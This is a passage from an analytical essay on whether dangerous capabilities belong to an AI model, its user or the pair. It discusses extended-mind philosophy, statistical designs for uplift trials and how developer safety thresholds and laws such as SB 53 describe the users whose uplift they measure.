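The trust condition, in Adams and Aizawa's summary of Clark's view, is that a person shouldn't usually examine critically what the resource supplies. The programmers in METR's first trial rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, so they don't meet this condition. Someone who believed every suggestion would meet it, but would probably write worse code. Clark and Chalmers accept that an extended mind can be wrong. They describe a twin of Otto who wrote down the museum's address as 51st Street by mistake, so he believes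 it is there and walks to the wrong place. Their conditions concern how closely a person has integrated a tool, not how well the person performs with it.

Novices in a one-day trial have little time to develop habits, and most of those in the Scale Labs biology study tried to check what the models told them. They don't have a lasting partnership like Otto's with his notebook. But Clark's 2008 version of the parity principle, which the philosopher Michael Wheeler quotes, counts an outside process as part of thinking "for that time", so a novice and a model might form a system for an afternoon. Rupert warns that loose rules of this kind could leave us with a huge number of very short-lived systems. That is a serious problem for a theory of the mind but a smaller one for a claim about capability, since we can specify how long the pair worked together. A trial of new pairs may tell us little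 about established ones, because a pair may work much faster after months of practice.

The case for saying that the pair has the capability is weakest when the person launches an agent and leaves. Smart and his co-authors discuss a related case, a system they built called Digital Andy, which uses a language model to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. A separate app finds relevant passages in a database of 58 of Clark's publications and passes them to the model. They ask whether the database is part of the model's extended memory, as the notebook may be part of Otto's. Smart, the lead author, concludes that it isn't, though not all his co-authors agree. His reason is that the app starts the search and calls on the model, so one might as well say that the model is part of the app. Newer models that can start searches themselves would avoid this problem.

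Someone who launches an agent starts the process, as Otto does when he opens his notebook, but the agent then chooses each step, and most of the results never pass through the person's thinking. If the agent stops only to ask for a password, the person is almost one of its tools. Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers* (2024) reports that Chalmers expects social AI systems to extend the mind less as they become more like agents.

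Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models don't meet the conditions for autonomous agency. Even if they are right, that doesn't make a model part of its user's mind. A washing machine isn't an autonomous agent either, and it isn't part of its owner's mind. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose a category between a person's own intentions and an extended process. It might cover a writer who adopts a sentence that a model finished, since the writer neither planned the sentence nor simply looked it up.

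Hutchins's approach seems more useful than Otto's case for a launched agent, because the operator, the agent and the software around it resemble a crew in which one member does very little.

### Predicting the pair from its parts

Evaluators can't settle what a mind is, but they can test whether a pair's performance follows from facts about its members. Write the score of user *i* with model *j* as

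*Y*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ,

where *m* is the average over all pairs, *a*ᵢ is how far user *i* is above or below average, *b*ⱼ is the same for model *j*, and *g*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains for that particular pair. If *g* is always zero, the averages for users and models are enough to predict every pair's score.

In the invented example near the start, novices scored 25 per cent with model A and 10 per cent with model B, and experts scored 65 per cent with A. If *g* were zero, experts would score 65 + 10 − 25 = 50 per cent with B, but they scored 85. Measuring success on a different scale couldn't remove this discrepancy, because A is better for novices and B is better for experts. This kind of prediction fails whenever the ranking of two models reverses between users.

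That is a good reason to test pairs, but a weak reason to think the pair has something its members lack. We can predict whether a key will open a particular lock from the shapes of the two, though not from how many locks the key opens on average. Similarly, someone who knew that B's answers were terse and that experts could follow them might have predicted the 85 per cent. A separate measure of each person's ability with AI, like Riedl and Weidmann's, could also improve the prediction, and it would still describe the person rather than the pair.

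Describing a crew's members isn't enough to predict how the crew will perform, because the result also depends on who reports what to whom. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins reanalysed his videos to study how the team copes with disturbances, on the hypothesis that the way navigators use their bodies is part of the explanation. A list of what each sailor knows would leave this out. For a user and a model, the equivalent is the interface and the order of work. An evaluator who includes these may be able to predict the result, but the capability would still belong to the crew or the pair, because a group can have a capability even when we understand how it works.

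### Swapping one partner

Another test is to replace one partner and see whether the capability survives. Navy crews regularly replace their members. The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* describes how members of Hutchins's team of up to ten people moved through increasingly difficult jobs and could supervise those below them. The team can therefore lose a sailor and still fix the ship's position. The capability belongs to an organisation with trained people in its roles rather than to any particular set of sailors. Otto, by contrast, might get lost with somebody else's notebook.

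Swapping partners can also show that one of them supplies most of the capability. Biologists using Mythos Preview made about as many fatal mistakes in their virology protocols as the model did alone. If other biologists did just as well with it, saying that the pair had the capability would add little to saying that the model had it.

Researchers could test long-term users by having each do similar tasks with their own account and with another participant's, keeping the underlying model the same. Suppose they succeed 80 per cent of the time with their own accounts and 65 per cent with the swapped ones. The same people and accounts appear in both conditions, so differences in people's skill and in the quality of their notes cancel out. If we treat each account as a model in the formula, the averages of *a* and *b* are the same in both conditions and only *g* changes. The 15-point difference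 is due to the match between users and their accounts.

A third condition, with blank accounts, would help to explain the difference. If people succeeded 78 per cent of the time with a blank account, their own stored notes would add only 2 points, and most of the difference would come from people being misled by a stranger's notes.

Rupert could accept even a large effect. A shoe that someone has worn for a year may fit them better than it fits anyone else, but it isn't part of their foot. The effect would still matter to an evaluator, whatever we called it, because tests with strangers and new accounts will miss a capability that exists only in established pairs.

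### Who is responsible?

If the pair has the capability, the user and the developer might each try to blame the other. Latour's refusal to treat either the gun or the person as the killer raises the same worry. Suppose a novice has no chance of completing an attack alone, a model does nothing unless someone starts it, and together they succeed half the time. Removing either one lowers the chance of success by all 50 percentage points, so their contributions add up to 100 points although the total is only 50. Causal responsibility isn't a fixed amount to share out, so the user's contribution doesn't reduce the developer's.

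Blame also depends on what people knew and could control. No sailor works out the ship's position alone, but a navy can hold the captain responsible for running aground and a sailor responsible for a careless reading. With AI, the user chooses the goal, and the developer chooses the safeguards and who gets access. In the hardest cases, everyone acts reasonably and the result is still bad. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* therefore recommends judging the collaboration itself instead of each side's actions separately, starting with whether its design lets each side monitor the other.

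The extended mind would also have moral consequences. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Telakivi, in *AI-extenders and moral responsibility*, considers how such close coupling with AI might affect responsibility. If a chatbot were part of its user's mind, a developer who changed it overnight would be closer to altering a person's memory than to updating a product. The chatbot's contribution to a crime would also look more like the user's own act. That would make the user more responsible without excusing the developer, just as a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug is still to blame once the drug is part of the patient's body.

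## Thresholds and reports that name a user

Companies have to decide which safeguards a model needs even if philosophers disagree about whether a capability belongs to the model, the user or both. Many developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The thresholds for weapons usually describe the kind of person a model would have to help, so they apply to a model and a user together, although companies report the results as facts about the model.

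### Whom the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a High level and a more severe Critical level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High definitions that appear below with Anthropic's:

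| Threshold | User | Compared with | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The best AI models of 2023 | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon |
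| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Not stated | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's biology threshold look similar, but OpenAI's novice has a *relevant* background, so a software engineer fits Anthropic's description but may not fit OpenAI's. The trials used other criteria. Amazon's weapons-planning study excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree, although such a person is close to Anthropic's example of a CB-1 user.

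CB-2 is a different kind of threshold because it depends on whether the model can replace a specialist the team lacks, not on how much the model improves the team's chances. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models, but also thought that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. A model can be below CB-2 and still provide such uplift if it makes a skilled team much faster but can't replace the specialist the team needs.

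The users in the thresholds also change. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold to better match the threat it had in mind. So two verdicts a year apart may concern different users as well as different models.

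None of the weapons definitions specifies an amount of uplift. The commentary on OpenAI's framework points out that "enables them" could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, that is the difference between one success and 10,000. "Significantly help" is vague in the same way. Anthropic defends this by saying that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. That is reasonable, but a company could state the amount of uplift it is worried about even if it can't yet measure it well.

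OpenAI has acted before it had proof. In June 2025 it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level by giving what it called "novice uplift", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). It then classified ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI was concerned about helping experts as well as novices, though the High definition mentions only novices. The Critical level covers enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

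The cybersecurity definition leaves out the user, which makes some sense for agents that need little skill from the person who starts them. In 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework describes users by their resources. Its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources. Money and knowledge often go together, but a threshold based on resources would classify a rich amateur or a poor virologist differently from one based on knowledge.

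### What the laws describe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The phrase doesn't specify who receives the assistance. As the Amazon study found with chemistry, a model can often teach at an expert's level without improving its users' plans materially more than a search engine would.

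What counts as "expert-level" also depends on the tools the expert has. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the human used for comparison has access to AI. An expert working with a 2026 model sets a higher standard than the same expert did in 2020.

SB 53 does contain something like a control group. It excludes risks from information that was already publicly available, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore argue that the same information was in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot would have provided it.

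The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it assess several risks, including that a model could significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact those actors could have. Lower barriers mainly concern novices and greater impact mainly concerns experts, so a developer who tested only one group would cover only half of this risk. The code lists human uplift studies as one method developers can use, but does not specify how much uplift is too much.

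Some thresholds are not based on uplift. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools made AI research dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. It decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, which is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress.

### Control groups that move

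OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and CB-2 uses the AI models of 2023. Fixing the date matters because small gains add up. Suppose novices succeed at a task 1 per cent of the time with the old tools, and three successive models raise this to 4, 7 and 10 per cent. If a company set a limit of 5 percentage points and compared each model with its predecessor, no model would reach the limit, because each adds only 3 points. Compared with the old tools, the second model adds 6 points and exceeds the limit. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this gradual increase the "boiling frog" problem.

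The moving comparison is still useful, because if a rival's model already gives everyone a 10 per cent chance, withholding an equally good one may prevent very little. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must all approve the risk report. A report with both comparisons would show readers how much of the danger was new and how much the industry had already created.

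However, a control group from 2023 is hard to recreate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that search engines now include AI answers and that AI has written part of the web, so researchers may have to block certain sites. Participants can also cheat. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, as one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and gained as much from it as the group given AI, a true uplift of 10 points would appear as 8. Practitioners suggested using restricted laptops and letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty.

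People who have access to a model but don't use it dilute the result in the same way. If 60 per cent of those with access use the model and gain 10 points, the average gain from access is only 6 points. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the effect of access as the main result and the effect on actual users as a check. For misuse, the effect on actual users may be more relevant, because an attacker who has sought out a model will presumably use it.

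### What a reader needs to know

Readers often can't tell how researchers ran an uplift study. Paskov and colleagues conducted their 16 interviews in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies. The studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and three were not expected to become public. One practitioner complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about why companies leave these details out.

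*Principles and Guidelines*, published in May 2026, avoids "uplift" as its main term. The word implies improvement, but a trial can find that AI slowed people down. Organisations also use it differently. RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The guidelines use "treatment effect" instead, which can be positive, negative or zero. This term is more precise, but policymakers are unlikely to give up a word already in their thresholds, and "negative uplift" is clear enough if a report defines it.

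Under the 33 guidelines, researchers should also measure participants' expertise and skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and give each group a similar mix of both. Expertise and AI skill are likely to change the effect of AI access, and measurements taken afterwards could be influenced by that access. The guidelines are still a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them turn out better.

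STREAM, from August 2025, has 28 criteria that readers can use to score a company's report on chemistry and biology tests. It covers benchmarks, not uplift trials. Even so, companies following it should state the kind of attacker they have in mind, which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and when they chose those scores. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company should give it to an independent body that can vouch for it.

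An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on uplift trials. Researchers who studied "novices" should explain how they decided who counted as one, how they recruited them, and what AI training they gave them. They should also report which models participants used, whether safeguards were on, and what the study was too small to detect. The appendix also discusses participants chosen for convenience. AI companies sometimes recruit their own employees, and secret work may require people with security clearance, but both groups may know far more than the attackers they stand in for.

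### Users now and users later

The same model could give practised users much more uplift than it gives today's users. Suppose novices succeed 1 per cent of the time without AI and 4 per cent with a new model, but would succeed 12 per cent of the time with that model after two years of using such tools. The model's uplift is then 3 percentage points now and 11 points later, unless better search engines have also raised the success rate without AI.

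The later figure matters more when a company publishes a model's parameters. The company usually can't take them back, so it should plan for the practised user from the start. If it runs the model on its own computers instead, it can repeat the trial each year and tighten the safeguards if users improve.

Researchers can estimate the later figure by training participants, but STREAM warns that a course on using AI for biology may also teach some biology. If only the AI group takes the course, the measured uplift from the model will include the effect of that teaching. Giving both groups the same course avoids this.

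Users' growing skill also distorts comparisons between years. For example, a 2025 trial might find an uplift of 3 points from one model, and a 2026 trial with similar people might find 8 points from its successor. If the people in the second trial would have gained 6 points from the old model, because they had become better at using chatbots, the new model accounts for only 2 points of the 5-point increase. Researchers could find this out by giving some of the 2026 participants the old model, as METR did when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. This requires the developer to keep the old version available and unchanged, which several practitioners wanted companies to guarantee.

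### From a trial to a population of attackers

Even a well-reported trial describes its participants, and a regulator wants to know about attackers. To get from one to the other, divide the attackers into groups, multiply the number of attempts in each group by that group's change in success, and add the results:

extra successes = Σ *N*ₖ × (*p*₁ₖ − *p*₀ₖ),

where *N*ₖ is the number of attempts by group *k*, *p*₀ₖ and *p*₁ₖ are that group's chances of success without and with the model, and Σ means "add up over the groups". With invented numbers:

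| | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 20 |
| Experts | 50 | 10% | 30% | 10 |

The model adds 30 successes to the 15 that would have happened anyway. A trial with equal numbers of novices and experts would have found an average gain of 10.1 percentage points. Multiplying that gain by the 10,050 attempts gives about 1,015 extra successes, more than thirty times the actual number, because the calculation assumes that half of the attackers are experts.

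AI may also lead more people to try. If novice attempts rose from 10,000 to 15,000, novices would succeed 45 times instead of 10. That is 35 extra successes instead of 20, and the additional 15 come from the 5,000 new attempts.

Safeguards work in the other direction. If only 10 per cent of the novices and 60 per cent of the experts could get past them, the original 30 extra successes would fall to 2 by novices and 6 by experts. If one group's attacks do more damage, each of its successes should count for more. If an expert's attack typically harmed ten times as many people as a novice's, the experts in the table would account for five times as much of the added harm as the novices, even though they add half as many successes.

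The method's weakness is that the size of a group multiplies the uncertainty as well as the effect. For example, Active Site's laboratory trial couldn't rule out a gain of 6.9 percentage points for novices. Over 10,000 novice attempts, that would mean 690 extra successes, which is absurd for people who start with a 0.1 per cent chance. Applying the ratio of success rates with and without AI gives a more believable range. The trial's interval for that ratio was 0.24 to 2.62, so the ten successes expected without AI would become roughly 2 to 26. This assumes that AI multiplies a tiny chance by the same factor as a moderate one. Nobody has shown that, but it is a better guess than assuming the same gain in points.

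The method also can't supply an effect for a group that nobody tested. A trial of biology students may provide the novices' row, but the experts' row must come from another study or from someone's judgement, and the report should make clear which. The numbers of attempts are guesses too, but they are worth writing down because two people who disagree about a model's danger may find they agree about the trial and disagree about how many experts would ever try.

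### A bare claim and a full one

"The model gives no uplift" is the kind of sentence that people repeat from a report's summary. A full version, with invented details, might be:

> From March to May 2026, researchers randomly assigned 400 science graduates with no laboratory training to use either model M or the internet without AI. The model ran in an ordinary chat window with its safety filters off, and everyone had 40 hours to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. With the model, 11 per cent of plans were workable, compared with 10 per cent without it, a difference of 1 percentage point (95 per cent interval −5 to +7). Claims about experts, longer projects or versions of the model that act as agents would need separate evidence.

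This is close to the template in *Principles and Guidelines*, which ends with a statement of how far the result extends. The date, the interface and the state of the safeguards should be listed separately, because any of them can change the result even when the model's name stays the same.

The trial didn't find a clear gain, but its interval includes a gain of 7 points, from 10 to 17 per cent, so "no uplift" is the wrong summary. If the company had decided beforehand that only a gain of 10 points would worry it, it could fairly conclude that the true gain was probably smaller than that. If its limit was 5 points, the trial didn't settle whether the true gain exceeded it. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,600 people.

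For the same reason, safety work needs care in applying the recommendation in *Principles and Guidelines* that new claims about AI's effects meet a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold protects readers from false claims that AI helps, but if evaluators treat a model as harmless until a trial meets it, more dangerous models get through. The guidelines offer a remedy called equivalence testing, which places the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. Researchers choose the largest effect they could tolerate and check whether the data exclude anything bigger.

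### One verdict for one model

A company might object that this detail doesn't help it decide whether to release a model. It can't release the model to novices only, so someone has to reach a verdict on the model itself.

Companies sometimes release one model differently to different people, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The objection is stronger when a developer publishes a model's parameters, since everyone then gets the same model. But a company could still base a single decision about a model on separate evidence about each named group of users, by refusing to release the model if it exceeds the limit for any of them.

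The alternative is to reduce the results to one number, and the choice of number can decide which model looks worse. Suppose two models have these invented results, with the same 10,000 novice attempts and 50 expert attempts as before:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (0.1% without AI) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Experts (10% without AI) | 15% | 40% |
| Model alone | 5% | 5% |
| Extra successes | 42.5 | 25 |

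Averaged over the expected attackers, P is more dangerous. For the most capable plausible user, Q is. Tested alone, the two are equally dangerous.

The average is the only one of these numbers that measures expected attacks, which is presumably what a regulator cares about most. But it depends on guesses about who will attack. In this example, Q becomes the more dangerous model if experts make more than 120 attempts instead of 50, and hardly anyone could know that number so precisely.

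Testing the most capable plausible user avoids those guesses and allows for people getting better with practice. But the most capable users, such as a national weapons laboratory, may already succeed so often that they have little to gain. Anthropic's CB-2 sensibly deals with this by describing a team that has money and trained scientists but lacks one rare specialist. Evaluators should look for the user with the most to gain, who may be a novice, a small group or a skilled team, depending on what the model is good at. Testing only experts would have missed what P does for novices.

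The model's own score is the easiest to get, and a company can measure it again for every new version. As with hacking agents, if the model fails even for a well-equipped test team, its score is a good first check on novices. It is a poor check on experts, who in this example succeed eight times as often with Q as Q does alone. A company could therefore use the model's own score to decide which novice trials to skip, and set its release limits by the group with the most to gain. It would need the average mainly to judge how much harm a safeguard prevents, since a filter that stops every novice but few experts may prevent a great deal of harm with P and much less with Q.
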